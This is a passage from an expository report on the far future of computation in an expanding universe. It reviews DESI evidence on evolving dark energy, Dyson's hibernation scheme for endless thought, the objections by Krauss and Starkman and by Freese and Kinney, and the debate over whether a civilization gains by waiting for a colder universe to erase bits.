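All these limits assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, is a cosmological constant. Ord sorts the alternatives by w, the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density, which is −1 for a cosmological constant. If w stays between −1 and −1/3, the expansion keeps accelerating and the number of reachable galaxies is still finite. If w is above −1/3, the acceleration stops and no galaxy is permanently out of reach, though most matter may have decayed before anyone gets to it. If w stays below −1, dark energy would eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms.

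Recent galaxy maps from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) suggest that dark energy may be weakening. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) combines these maps with observations of supernovae and the cosmic background radiation, and calls the evidence compelling. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas, 2026) reports that several models fit the first-year data best if dark energy has recently thinned by about 10 percent. Leaving out 194 nearby supernovae removes almost all of that preference, possibly because the nearby and distant samples don't match properly. The three-year data favour a change even without supernovae.

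The apparent change in dark energy could also come from the uneven distribution of matter. Macpherson and Valogiannis (2026), in *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy*, simulated 20 observers in a universe with a cosmological constant, and one of them inferred values consistent with DESI's.

One model that Gialamas fits to the data gives a 93.8 percent probability that the energy of empty space will end up negative, which would make the expansion stop and reverse. That figure depends heavily on the model and its starting assumptions. In the single best fit, which falls in the other 6.2 percent, dark energy settles at a little over half its present density, and the final horizon is about a third farther away than under a cosmological constant. If the universe does collapse, no galaxy will be too far away to reach eventually, but a civilization will have to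 finish its work before the end, and the model doesn't fix when the contraction would begin.

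## Could a civilization go on computing forever?

A civilization that can reach only a finite store of matter and energy will eventually run out if it uses energy at a steady rate. But the physicist Freeman Dyson argued in *Time Without End* (1979) that a finite store could support thought forever if the thinkers kept getting colder and slower. He assumed that the universe would cool without limit. A cosmological constant would prevent such cooling, although dark energy that faded away might not.

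### Thinking slowly in the cold

Dyson assumed that a mind depends on how its parts are organized, not on what they are made of. If consciousness needed flesh and blood, it would need liquid water and a steady supply of energy to keep warm, and it would end when the fuel ran out. Under his assumption, minds could move into whatever bodies work best in the cold.

He then proposed the biological scaling hypothesis, a rule for comparing warm minds with cold ones. According to the hypothesis, if a creature were copied exactly, except that every energy in it was half as large and its surroundings were half as hot, the copy would be alive and have the same experiences at half the speed. Quantum mechanics makes this plausible, because the energies in a system determine how fast its state changes. Halving all of them produces the same sequence of states, but each change takes twice as long.

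Dyson acknowledged that nobody could test the hypothesis. It compares different creatures, each adapted to its own temperature. It does not apply to a single lizard as it cools, because the lizard's metabolism falls much faster than its temperature. Building such creatures would be hard, because the mass and charge of the electron fix the energies inside ordinary atoms. A copy of a creature that worked at much smaller energies would need a different design, probably with its parts much farther apart.

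If the hypothesis is right, a being's experience depends on its temperature θ as well as on the time that passes. Dyson called the combination subjective time:

u(t) = f ∫ θ(t′) dt′, from 0 to t.

He set f at 1/300 per kelvin per second, so that a person at 300 K has one unit of subjective time, roughly one moment of consciousness, each second. A copy at 150 K would need two seconds for the same moment.

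Dyson measured a being's complexity, Q, by the number of bits of entropy it produces in each moment. A person gives off about 200 watts of heat at 300 K, which makes Q about 10²³ bits. For all of humanity, Q is about 10³³ bits. Krauss and Starkman point out that much of a person's heat has nothing to do with thinking. A smaller Q would reduce the amount of energy needed but wouldn't affect whether that amount is finite.

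A being at temperature θ has fθ moments per second. Each moment produces Q bits of entropy, and getting rid of each bit takes an energy of kθ ln 2. The power it needs is therefore

P = kfQθ² ln 2.

Halving the temperature halves the speed of thought but cuts the power to a quarter, so each subjective moment takes half as much energy. Suppose the temperature θ falls with time t in proportion to 1/tᵖ. Subjective time grows without limit if p is no more than 1, and the total energy used is finite if p is more than 1/2. Any p above 1/2 and up to 1 would therefore seem to allow endless thought on a finite store of energy.

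### Hibernation

Waste heat spoils this simple plan. Dyson proved that the most power a radiator with N electrons can give off falls as θ³, whereas the power that the being uses falls only as θ². Below a temperature of about

θ_min = (Q/N) × 10⁻¹² K,

the being would produce heat faster than it could radiate it. For humanity, with a radiator containing as many electrons as the Earth's biosphere (about 10⁴²), the limit is 10⁻²¹ K. That is extraordinarily cold, but a being that stays at any fixed temperature uses energy at a fixed rate and will exhaust a finite store.

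Dyson's solution was for the being to hibernate, staying awake for only a fraction g of the time while its radiator gives off heat continuously. Subjective time then accumulates at the rate fgθ, and the average power is kfQgθ² ln 2. The minimum temperature falls from θ_min to gθ_min. If g shrinks in proportion to θ, this minimum falls as fast as the being cools, so the being never reaches it.

In Dyson's example, the temperature and the waking fraction both fall as t^(−3/8), starting from 300 K and full-time activity at the present age of the universe, t₀. Subjective time then accumulates at a rate proportional to t^(−3/4), so the total grows as t^(1/4) and has no upper limit. The average power falls as t^(−9/8), and

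∫ (t/t₀)^(−9/8) dt, from t₀ to infinity, = 8t₀.

Computing forever therefore takes only as much energy as running at today's power for eight times the present age of the universe. Other exponents also work if they are above 1/3, which keeps the energy finite, and no more than 1/2, which keeps subjective time infinite.

| Age of the universe (today = 1) | Temperature | Fraction of time awake | Subjective time (today = 1) | Share of the energy used | Typical wavelength of the waste heat |
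|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 K | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 mm |
| 256 | 38 K | 1/8 | 4 | 50% | 0.08 mm |
| 10⁸ | 0.3 K | 1/1,000 | 100 | 90% | 1 cm |
| 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ K | 10⁻⁶ | 10,000 | 99% | 10 m |
| 10²⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ K | 10⁻⁹ | 1 million | 99.9% | 10 km |

Dyson estimated that a society as complex as humanity would need a total of 6 × 10³⁷ ergs, or 6 × 10³⁰ joules, to last forever. He equated this with eight hours of sunlight, but the Sun, at 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, emits that much in a little over four. He also estimated that the energy in a galaxy could indefinitely support a society 10²⁴ times as complex.

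### Krauss and Starkman's objections

Dyson wrote two decades before astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Krauss and Starkman reviewed his argument in 1999, soon after that discovery, and concluded that life cannot last forever in any expanding universe.

Krauss and Starkman first asked whether a civilization could collect energy without end. Gravity can pull in matter only from a limited region, so they looked at other sources. A black hole absorbing background radiation could gather an unlimited amount only if it started with roughly 10,000 times the mass of the visible universe. Cosmic strings, hypothetical threads of energy left over from the early universe, keep the same energy per metre as space expands, so a civilization might try to consume one from its loose ends. But any process that can cut a string can also happen naturally, and black holes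 forming along the strings would eventually swallow the whole network. De Sitter radiation can't serve as fuel either, because cooling a body enough to absorb it takes more energy than the radiation supplies.

None of this undermines Dyson's plan, which assumes a finite supply of energy from the start. Krauss and Starkman also calculate that the available energy could support beings with metabolisms like ours for more than 10⁵⁰ years.

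The de Sitter temperature is a more serious problem. Dyson's being must keep cooling, but a cosmological constant stops the surroundings from falling below about 10⁻³⁰ K. At that temperature, every moment takes at least QkT ln 2 of energy, so a finite store of energy supports a finite number of moments, however long the being sleeps between them. J. Richard Gott, John Barrow and Frank Tipler had noticed the problem independently, according to Krauss and Starkman's article in Scientific American. The objection is decisive if dark energy is constant, but on the schedule in the table, the being would not reach the minimum temperature until the universe was about 10⁹⁶ years old.

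#### Alarm clocks

A hibernating being also needs something to wake it. Krauss and Starkman argue that an ordinary clock, which runs all the time, would run into the same heat limit as a being that never slept. They instead imagine two balls that drift slowly towards each other and ring a bell when they collide. Longer waits need slower balls, and eventually the uncertainty principle makes their positions and speeds too imprecise for them to meet on time.

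Over a wait t, the position of a ball with mass m becomes uncertain by at least about √(ħt/m). This uncertainty must be much smaller than the starting distance L, so the wait must be much shorter than mL²/ħ. For one-kilogram balls a metre apart, this limit is 3 × 10²⁶ years. Making the clock ten times as long allows waits a hundred times as long, so the uncertainty principle does not rule out ever-longer waits if the clock can keep growing.

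The alarms can also run on a finite amount of energy if the surroundings keep cooling. If each alarm dissipates a few kT and each wait lasts 1 percent of the universe's age at the time, an infinite series of alarms on Dyson's schedule needs only about 270 times as much energy as the first alarm. If the temperature never falls below some minimum above zero, every alarm uses at least a fixed amount of energy, and the series eventually exhausts the store.

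Reliability is harder to achieve. If each alarm has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, one will probably fail within the first million or so, and the being will never wake again. The chance of failure must shrink over time, quickly enough that the sum of these chances over all alarms stays small. For example, if the nth alarm fails with probability 10⁻⁶/n², the chance that any of them ever fails is less than two in a million. Krauss and Starkman doubt that a finite amount of matter can keep getting more reliable. By Dyson's own estimate, even the most rigid solid flows like a liquid over 10⁶⁵ years, because its atoms tunnel past one another.

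Krauss and Starkman think the sleeping mind would fail for similar reasons. Contact with the surroundings helps suppress quantum fluctuations, but hibernation requires isolation. In *Receding stars will leave us out in the cold*, Brooks (1999) reports Dyson's reply that such fluctuations are unimportant in a cloud of dust grains that communicate by electric and magnetic fields. That may protect the mind's memory, but the mind would still need an alarm clock to wake it.

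#### Losing thermal contact

Background radiation thins out so quickly that any body will absorb only a finite number of its photons over all future time. Krauss and Starkman conclude that a computer eventually loses thermal contact with its surroundings. Reversible computing would then no longer work without loss, because it depends on staying in equilibrium with a heat bath.

Losing heat is different, because a body can emit photons without absorbing any. But Krauss and Starkman also point out that Dyson's formula for radiated power fails when the wavelength of the heat radiation becomes much larger than the radiator. Emission also drops steeply once kT is smaller than the gaps between the body's energy levels. A civilization can avoid these problems only by enlarging the radiator forever. On the schedule in the table, the radiator would need to be about 10 kilometres across when the universe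 is 10²⁴ times its present age, which a civilization could manage.

#### Finite memory and finite states

Krauss and Starkman argue that even with reversible computing, a civilization with finite matter would eventually need energy to record new observations or start new calculations. Its memory would be finite, so it would have to erase old data to make room, and each erasure uses energy. A mind could avoid erasure by rearranging the same data forever, but they say this should not count as life.

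Dyson had anticipated the memory problem in 1979. He agreed that a fixed number of atoms can hold only a limited amount of digital data, and proposed storing information in quantities that vary continuously, such as the angle between two stars. As the stars move apart, an observer can measure the angle to more and more digits, so the capacity of this analog memory grows in proportion to the logarithm of time.

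Krauss and Starkman's most general objection comes from quantum mechanics. A finite system has only a limited number of states below any given energy, and there is a gap between its lowest energy and the next. A battery with a finite charge could power infinitely many operations only by delivering ever smaller amounts of energy. But a battery of fixed size cannot release less than the smallest gap between its energy levels, so it can power only finitely many operations. The same limit applies to anything else of fixed size that a civilization could build.

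### Would an analog mind do better?

Two years later, in *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, Dyson (2001) accepted this argument for digital life but not for analog life. His example of analog life was the Black Cloud, a living cloud of dust grains in space, from a novel by the astronomer Fred Hoyle. Dyson claimed that such a cloud has no energy gap because it expands as it cools.

Dyson's claim that the number of states grows as L^(3/2) is easy to check. A grain in a cloud of size L has roughly (L Δp/h)³ states available, where Δp is the spread of its momentum and h is Planck's constant. The grain's kinetic energy falls as 1/L, as do the electric and gravitational energies, so its momentum falls as 1/√L. L Δp therefore grows as √L, and the number of states as L^(3/2). The gaps between a grain's energy levels shrink as 1/L², faster than its kinetic energy, so the grains never freeze into their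 lowest state.

Bekenstein's bound also allows this, because the information it permits is proportional to radius as well as energy. But doubling the size of the cloud adds only one and a half bits per grain, and expanding it a thousandfold adds only 15.

More available states do not by themselves give the cloud a working memory, because if the grains move at random, the states hold only noise. To store data in a grain's position, the cloud has to put the grain there and protect it from disturbance, which uses up negentropy. A digital memory protects data by pushing each element back to the nearest permitted value, such as 0 or 1. An analog memory has no permitted values to return to, and the motions of many grains pulling on one another are chaotic, so small errors grow. If the cloud divided its positions into coarse steps to correct them, it would be digital again. Dyson mentions a theorem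 by Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards that a simple analog computer can produce numbers no digital computer can calculate, but he grants that it doesn't show analog life would survive.

A cosmological constant would also limit the cloud's size. Expansion would pull apart a cloud of the Sun's mass held together only by gravity once its radius exceeded about 360 light years. Whatever its mass, a cloud could not work as a single system if it extended beyond the cosmological horizon. It would therefore have a finite number of states after all, and it could not cool below the de Sitter temperature.

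The disagreement therefore depends more on whether the system can grow than on whether it is analog or digital. Krauss and Starkman are right about a machine of fixed size, but an expanding system can keep shrinking its energy gap, as Dyson argued. Nobody has shown, however, that a cloud could compute reliably while it did so. In principle a digital machine might also shrink its gaps by spreading its parts out, but it would still have the same number of bits. Neither side persuaded the other, and Krauss and Starkman wrote in Scientific American that they believed life to be digital in the long run.

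### What if dark energy weakens?

Freese and Kinney (2002), in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, found that acceleration alone does not defeat Dyson's plan. The horizon's temperature is proportional to the expansion rate H, so there is a permanent floor only if H settles at a fixed value. How H changes depends on w, the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density. If w is constant and dark energy dominates,

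dH/dt = −(3/2)(1 + w)H².

A cosmological constant has w = −1, so the right-hand side is zero and H stays fixed. For any constant w above −1, H and the horizon's temperature both fall as 1/t. Dyson's being can cool more slowly, as t^(−1/3) to t^(−1/2), so its surroundings stay colder than it is. Even w = −0.99 would be enough. The expansion could accelerate forever and leave the civilization with a finite store of matter, but its total energy needs could still be finite.

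If w changes with time, dark energy can weaken too slowly for the being to keep its total energy use finite. Freese and Kinney also studied quintessence, a form of dark energy that consists of a slowly changing field. They gave the field an energy density proportional to φⁿ, where φ is its strength and n is negative, so the energy falls as φ grows. If n is −4, the temperature falls as t^(−1/2), which is fast enough. If n is −1, it falls only as t^(−1/5), which is too slow, although it still approaches zero. The dividing line between the two cases is n = −2.

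They also considered quantum computing. If it reduced a mind's complexity from Q to log₂ Q, which is a very optimistic assumption, the mind would need vastly less energy at any given temperature. But this would change the total energy required only by a constant factor, so an infinite requirement would still be infinite.

#### The dispute over the ground state

Krauss and Starkman's quantum argument applies to every expanding universe, so it would rule out Dyson's plan even if dark energy weakened. Freese and Kinney reply that the horizon sets a minimum energy of about ħH, because a quantum wave longer than the distance to the horizon no longer behaves like a particle. If the expansion rate H keeps falling, this minimum falls too, and new lower-energy states keep appearing. In their view, a system can go on giving off heat and reaches its lowest state only after infinite subjective time.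 They call the argument speculative and say it is unclear whether such a system is finite.

The two sides seem to be counting states in different places. The new states Freese and Kinney describe belong to waves as large as the horizon, so they give the surroundings more ways to absorb heat. Krauss and Starkman consider the states inside the machine and explicitly exclude radiation that has escaped. A one-metre computer keeps the same energy gaps however far away the horizon is. Freese and Kinney's reply therefore works only if the machine can grow with the space available to it, as Dyson's cloud is supposed to.

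### What observations say about dark energy

The best current evidence that dark energy is changing comes from combining three kinds of measurement. DESI maps galaxies and uses a ripple of known length in their distribution to measure distances. Supernovae of a standard type show how the stretching of light relates to distance. The cosmic background radiation shows what conditions were like in the early universe. If dark energy is a cosmological constant, one expansion history should fit all three.

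Physicists express a mismatch in standard deviations (σ). If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a mismatch of at least 3σ about once in 370 tries, and one of at least 4.2σ about once in 37,000. Physicists usually require 5σ to claim a discovery.

In 2025, researchers using DESI's second set of maps found evidence that dark energy changes over time, with a significance between 2.8σ and 4.2σ depending on which collection of supernovae they used. *Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how later corrections brought the results closer together.

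| Supernovae combined with DESI's 2025 maps and the background radiation | Original result | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Pantheon+ | 2.8σ | 3.2σ |
| Union3 | 3.8σ | 3.4σ |
| Dark Energy Survey | 4.2σ | 3.2σ |

For Pantheon+ and Union3, researchers had measured the masses of some host galaxies inconsistently, and those masses affect estimates of a supernova's true brightness. The correction for the Dark Energy Survey improved the calibration and the treatment of dust. That analysis also used more data on the background radiation and a different statistical method, so its two figures are not exactly comparable.

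Camilleri and colleagues then merged the Pantheon+ and Dark Energy Survey collections into one set of 2,884 supernovae. Combined with the other measurements, this set favors changing dark energy at 3.3σ, or 3.1σ by another method. A Bayesian comparison, which penalizes models with more adjustable numbers, favors it only weakly. The corrections therefore removed the strongest result, but some evidence that dark energy changes remains.

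The Dark Energy Survey provides a partly independent check. It adds the clustering of galaxies and the slight distortion of their images by the gravity of intervening matter. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026) report in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* a preference for dark energy that changes over time of 2.2σ from the survey alone, 2.3σ with DESI's maps, and 3.0σ with the background radiation as well. The last figure drops to 2.6σ without supernovae, so supernovae cannot be the only cause of the preference. Leaving out each kind of measurement in turn gives between 2.3σ and 3.2σ.

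*Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 joint power spectrum and bispectrum analysis* (2026), a study of galaxy clustering in DESI's first-year data, finds dark energy within 2σ of a cosmological constant. However, in *Dark energy could be fading*, Schilling (2026) quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans saying she is "very convinced" by the evidence for fading. That evidence is strong enough to take seriously, but further corrections could still weaken it.

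The Euclid space telescope should provide another test. *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)* (Aussel, 2026) reports that the first part of the release, with images, spectra and catalogues, came out in November 2026, and that the products needed for cosmology will follow in June 2027.

### Why past change does not settle the far future

Most of these studies describe dark energy with the formula

w = w₀ + w_a(1 − a),

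where a is the scale factor, w₀ is today's value of w and w_a measures how much it has changed. Camilleri and colleagues find w₀ = −0.86 and w_a = −0.60. That gives w = −1.16 when distances were half what they are now. By this fit, dark energy was becoming denser in the past and is now thinning out.

The formula gives absurd results when extended far into the future. By the time distances are 4.1 times today's, w reaches +1, the highest value that an ordinary quintessence field with positive energy can have, and it keeps rising. Afshordi (2026), in *Does the Universe Run on a Different G?*, says the formula is a useful description but not a theory, because it gives no physical reason for the two numbers. Abbott and colleagues add that in the simplest models, which have a single field, w cannot cross from below −1 to above it, which the fit requires.

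DESI's measurements also cover only a short stretch of cosmic history. Distances have grown about fivefold, or fewer than three doublings, since the earliest period in its maps. They must double about a hundred more times before the background radiation cools to the de Sitter floor, and Dyson's plan depends on what happens after that.

A recent change in dark energy would be compatible with several different futures. Its density could settle at a lower constant value, which would bring back the temperature floor at a slightly lower value. The density could also fade towards zero, either fast enough for Dyson's plan to work or too slowly. Freese and Kinney's simplest case, a constant w above −1, fits the data poorly, since Camilleri and colleagues find strong tension between the different measurements when they hold w constant.

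Dark energy might not be changing. Afshordi and his colleagues propose that gravity is slightly weaker on the scale of the universe than on the scale of the solar system. This idea needs one extra parameter, instead of the two needed to describe changing dark energy. If it is right, dark energy could still be a cosmological constant, and the temperature floor would remain.

A collapse would be worse for Dyson's plan than a cosmological constant. Dyson found that a being couldn't fit infinite subjective time into the last moments of a collapsing universe, even though it could think faster and faster as the universe heated up. If τ is the time left before the end, the temperature rises as τ^(−2/3), and a being whose own temperature rises at the same rate has finite subjective time but needs infinite energy. Running hotter doesn't reduce the energy needed, and running cooler leaves subjective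 time finite. Schilling calls a collapse a remote possibility, but in one of the models that Gialamas fitted to DESI's data, negative dark energy, and hence a collapse, was very likely. The estimates can differ this much because the forecast depends heavily on the choice of model.

### Infinite time, infinite operations and infinite thoughts

"Computing forever" can mean lasting for an infinite time, performing infinitely many operations, or having infinitely many different thoughts.

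Lasting for an infinite time is the least demanding goal. In an endlessly expanding universe, even a frozen rock might last forever if matter is stable. Dyson's plan assumes that protons never decay, and it would end early if they do. The last row of his timetable above falls at about 10³⁴ years, close to the experimental lower limit on the proton's lifetime for the best-tested modes of decay. A civilization that lost its matter then would have had about a million times the subjective time that the table assigns to the present.

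Performing infinitely many operations on a finite supply of energy requires surroundings that cool without limit and a machine that can keep growing. Reversible computing does not remove these requirements, because radiation at the de Sitter temperature floor would still cause errors at some rate, however low, and correcting each one would use at least a fixed amount of energy. A civilization could still perform far more operations by waiting for its surroundings to cool, as the next section discusses.

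Having infinitely many different thoughts also requires memory that grows without limit. A machine with N bits has 2ᴺ possible states. If it follows fixed rules and receives nothing new from outside, it must return to an earlier state within 2ᴺ steps and then repeat itself forever. Krauss and Starkman warn that eternity would then become "a prison". For a memory with 10⁵⁰ bits, about what an Earth mass could hold at one bit per atom, 2ᴺ steps is too many for the limit to matter in practice, though it is still finite.

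To avoid repetition, the memory must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps. On Dyson's schedule, the number of conscious moments grows as t^(1/4), so the memory needs at least a quarter of a bit more each time the universe doubles in age. His analog memory could meet this requirement with a single angle that gains one bit per doubling. That would leave very little room for learning, since each such angle would gain only about 80 bits over the next 10³⁴ years.

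Freese and Kinney conclude that in an accelerating universe life might be immortal but no individual could be, because material for new memory keeps moving out of reach. The same expansion would carry away the distant stars whose angles Dyson proposed to measure. To keep having new thoughts, a civilization would have to get the extra memory from a growing structure of its own.

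## Does waiting for a colder universe buy more computation?

A joule can erase about 4 × 10²² bits if the heat goes into today's sky at 2.7 K. With the sky at the de Sitter temperature, the same joule could erase 10³⁰ times as many. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that to compute as much as possible, a civilization should collect its resources early and then stay inactive until the universe is cold. They call this aestivation, after the animals that sleep through a hot summer. Unlike Dyson's beings, which hibernate repeatedly to let their heat escape, an aestivating civilization sleeps once, before it starts computing. Bennett and colleagues reply that a civilization can erase a great many bits today without reducing the number it can erase later.

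### The argument for waiting

Suppose a civilization has a fixed store of energy and can turn all of it into work. It computes reversibly wherever it can, so it draws on the store mainly to correct errors and make blank memory, which both involve erasing bits. If the heat goes into surroundings at temperature T, a store of energy E is enough for at most

N = E / (kT ln 2) erasures.

A refrigerator doesn't get around this limit. If the computer runs at a temperature T_c, below the temperature T of its surroundings, erasing a bit releases only kT_c ln 2 of heat, but the refrigerator must then pump that heat out. *Slysh haloes* (Garrett 2026), a study of how astronomers might detect very cold computers, gives the least work needed to remove heat Q as Q(T − T_c)/T_c, which is k(T − T_c) ln 2 for one bit. Adding the kT_c ln 2 for the erasure itself brings the total back to kT ln 2. The minimum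 energy per bit therefore depends on the temperature of the coldest heat bath available, which Sandberg and colleagues take to be the background radiation.

The cosmic background cools exponentially, so the number of bit erasures per joule grows exponentially until the temperature levels off in about 1.4 trillion years. By then, a joule will allow 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it does today, because the temperature will have fallen from 2.7 K to 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K. The Earth's mass-energy alone could then power about a hundred times as many erasures as the mass-energy of the whole observable universe could today.

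The temperature floor also gives the civilization a reason to stop waiting. If the sky kept cooling forever, waiting a little longer would always allow more computation, so the civilization would never compute anything. *Landauer erasure and horizon information in an expanding universe* (2026) derives the same stopping point from the horizon's temperature, which falls only while the expansion rate falls.

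Energy used 17 billion years before the background reaches its minimum temperature allows only 37 percent as many erasures as the same energy used at the minimum, and energy used 170 billion years before allows less than a hundredth of one percent as many. A civilization whose minds run on computers could pause them until then, so nobody would experience the delay.

Sandberg and colleagues think the argument would survive some changes in cosmology. If dark energy would eventually tear the universe apart, the civilization would have to use all its resources before then, but they expect any such date to be very distant. If there were no horizon radiation, the civilization should wait even longer, until protons or black holes were about to decay or its own waste heat mattered more than the sky's temperature.

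### A computer the size of a supercluster

A computer also heats itself, so a cold sky helps only if the computer uses energy slowly or has a very large surface. Sandberg and colleagues model it as a black sphere of radius r that uses power P. The sphere radiates 4πr²σT⁴ and absorbs 4πr²σT_dS⁴ from a sky at the de Sitter temperature. The difference has to equal P, which gives

T = [P/(4πσr²) + T_dS⁴]^(1/4).

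A spherical computer as large as a supercluster of galaxies, with a radius of 163 million light years, would stay near 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ K if it ran on a total of one watt. It could then erase 3.8 × 10³³ bits a second.

Well above the temperature floor, the computer's temperature T is proportional to P^(1/4), where P is the power it uses, so the total number of erasures from a fixed store of energy is proportional to P^(−1/4). Using the energy 10,000 times more slowly lowers the temperature by a factor of ten and allows ten times as many erasures.

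The power levels and durations that Sandberg and his co-authors give imply an energy supply of about 1.8 × 10⁶² joules, the mass-energy of 2 × 10⁴⁵ kilograms of ordinary matter. The table compares their three ways of using this energy with using it at today's cosmic background temperature.

| Strategy | Temperature | Power | Time taken | Erasures | Gain over today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend it under today's sky | 2.7 K | | | 7 × 10⁸⁴ | 1 |
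| Finish in 10³³ years, before protons decay | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K | 5.7 × 10²¹ W | 10³³ years | 2.5 × 10⁹⁰ | 360,000 |
| Stay at 10⁻⁸ K | 10⁻⁸ K | about 10¹⁰ W | 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ years | about 10⁹³ | 270 million |
| Stay close to the floor | about 10⁻³⁰ K | about 10⁻⁷⁵ W | about 10¹³⁰ years | about 10¹¹⁵ | 10³⁰ |

For the second row, Sandberg and colleagues give 10⁸⁰ erasures, which doesn't match their formula. At 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K, erasing a bit takes 7.3 × 10⁻²⁹ joules, and dividing the stored energy by that figure gives 2.5 × 10⁹⁰ erasures. If 10⁸⁰ were right, the civilization could erase more bits by using all its energy today.

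With the error corrected, waiting still increases the total computation in this model, but if matter lasts only 10³³ years, the multiplier is 360,000 instead of 10³⁰. Experiments have ruled out a proton lifetime that short for the best-tested decay modes, but even if matter lasted ten times as long, the total would rise by only 78 percent. The 10⁹³ erasures at 10⁻⁸ K require matter to last more than 10⁴⁴ years. The 10¹¹⁵ erasures near the temperature floor would continue long after galaxy-mass black holes had evaporated.

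Sandberg and his co-authors consider 10⁻⁸ K the more realistic working temperature. Below it, bits flip mainly because of quantum tunnelling, so further cooling does little to prevent errors. The cosmic background radiation will cool to that temperature in about 270 billion years.

Near the floor, the sphere would take about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the entropy of a single bit. It may take even longer, because the typical wavelength of such cold radiation is about 700 times the sphere's radius, which is too long for the usual radiation formula to apply.

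The computer's size matters less. A sphere a hundredth as wide would be ten times hotter at the same power and would perform a tenth as many erasures, but it would be easier to build. Spreading the entire 2 × 10⁴⁵ kilograms over the full-sized sphere would leave only 0.07 grams per square metre, and the civilization would also be burning that matter as fuel.

### Erasing bits into a rock

Bennett and colleagues built a model in which the argument for waiting works. It has a memory full of random bits, a machine that erases them, a heat bath that gets colder, and a store of energy that can do a lot of work but has almost no internal states. The store and the machine have too few states to hold the memory's entropy, so the entropy has to go into the bath, and each erasure takes less energy as the bath cools. Sandberg confirmed that they had summarized his argument fairly.

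They object that the real universe is full of systems that can absorb entropy. A planet or gas cloud has a vast number of internal states, and as long as its parts are out of equilibrium, it can absorb one bit of entropy for each bit of negentropy it has left.

The two rocks at 400 K and 200 K from the start of this report show how this works. Let C be the heat capacity of each rock, the heat needed to warm it by one degree. When a small amount of heat q leaves the hot rock, an ideal engine can turn half of it into work, because 1 − 200/400 = ½. The other half flows into the cold rock. An erasing machine uses the work to clear

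(q/2) / (k × 200 K × ln 2) bits

and releases that energy into the cold rock as heat. The cold rock has then received all of q, and the combined energy of the two rocks hasn't changed.

As the temperatures converge, the engine gets less work from each joule, and it stops when both rocks reach 300 K. The entropy they have absorbed from the memory is

ΔS = C ln(300/400) + C ln(300/200) = C ln 1.125.

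One-kilogram rocks can absorb 10²⁵ bits, which equals the negentropy they started with. This limit doesn't depend on the temperature of the sky, so it is the same today as it would be in a trillion years.

### What a used-up reservoir is still worth

Once both rocks are at 300 K, they can power more erasures only by releasing heat into a colder sky, so the number of additional erasures depends on the sky's temperature.

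Bennett and colleagues calculate how much a reservoir at temperature T_R can do with a heat bath at temperature T. When the reservoir is at some temperature T′ and cools by dT′, it gives up C dT′ of heat, and an ideal engine turns a fraction 1 − T/T′ of it into work. The total work is

W = C ∫ (1 − T/T′) dT′, from T to T_R, = C[T_R − T − T ln(T_R/T)].

Dividing by kT ln 2 gives the number of erasures:

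N = (C / k ln 2) × [T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)].

For a reservoir at 300 K, the expression in square brackets is about 105 at the sky's current temperature and about 10³² at the de Sitter minimum temperature.

A greedy civilization, in Bennett and his co-authors' terms, runs the engine whenever there is any temperature difference. It gets the 105 immediately, which leaves its reservoir at 2.7 K. After the sky cools by a further small ΔT, the expression in brackets is only about ½(ΔT/T)². Halving the size of the cooling steps doubles their number but quarters the yield of each, so the total halves, and it approaches zero as the steps get smaller. A patient civilization runs the engine only once, at the end.

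Anything short of complete patience gains very little by comparison:

| When the civilization runs the engine | Total erasures, as a multiple of C/(k ln 2) |
|---|---|
| Now, and continuously from then on | 105 |
| Now, and each time the sky's temperature halves | 136 |
| Now, and each time it falls tenfold | 306 |
| Now, and each time it falls a thousandfold | about 10,000 |
| Once, at the floor | about 10³² |

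These totals assume the heat capacity stays constant. A real solid's heat capacity drops steeply at low temperatures, which lowers the totals but doesn't change the pattern.

The same formula makes it possible to check whether using the two rocks early has a hidden cost. Suppose the civilization leaves them at 400 K and 200 K until the sky has cooled to T. As a multiple of C/(k ln 2), with temperatures in kelvin, they then yield

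600/T − 2 − ln(80,000/T²).

If the civilization lets them equalize first, it gets ln 1.125 early and

600/T − 2 − ln(90,000/T²)

later. Since ln 1.125 is ln(90,000/80,000), the two totals are exactly the same. Erasing bits into the rocks today therefore costs nothing, provided the rocks keep their heat.

But the pair of rocks can absorb only about 10²⁵ bits now, while it could power about 2 × 10⁵⁸ erasures at the floor. The rebuttal removes the reason for a civilization to lie idle, but in this idealized model nearly all the erasures still happen in the far future.

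#### When waiting pays

According to Bennett and colleagues, a civilization has no reason to postpone its erasures until two conditions hold:

- It controls all the matter it can reach, well enough to stop that matter from wasting negentropy, either internally or by exchanging heat with the sky.
- It has used up the negentropy in that matter, so that everything is at the same temperature.

Neither condition is close to true today. Stars radiate light into cold space, and the negentropy in that light is lost whether or not anyone uses it, so a civilization gives up nothing by intercepting some of the light to run computers.

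Even a civilization that met both conditions might not have to wait yet. It could build a large, empty container to trap background radiation at the temperature of the sky, then use this radiation as a new reservoir and run an engine on the temperature difference between it and the warmer matter. The civilization would still control the photons that absorbed its entropy, so in principle it could reverse the transfer later and lose none of the benefit of waiting. It could repeat the process as long as it could find material for the walls. This gives it a reason to acquire even inert matter, which a later section discusses.

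The containers would have to be huge, because radiation at 2.7 K holds so little heat. Matching the heat capacity of a one-kilogram rock would take a cube about 240 kilometres on each side.

### How the two sides have argued

The disagreement predates both papers. In the mailing-list thread *for the fermi paradox fans* (June 2014), Sandberg asked Robin Hanson how anyone could reversibly dump a bit into the background radiation. Hanson replied that reversible erasure amounts to swapping an unwanted bit for a known one in a store of negentropy, which works like a large memory full of zeros. Sandberg accepted that this could work with a store of angular momentum, but he suspected that creating such a store would take more free energy today than in the far future, because the universe is warmer now.

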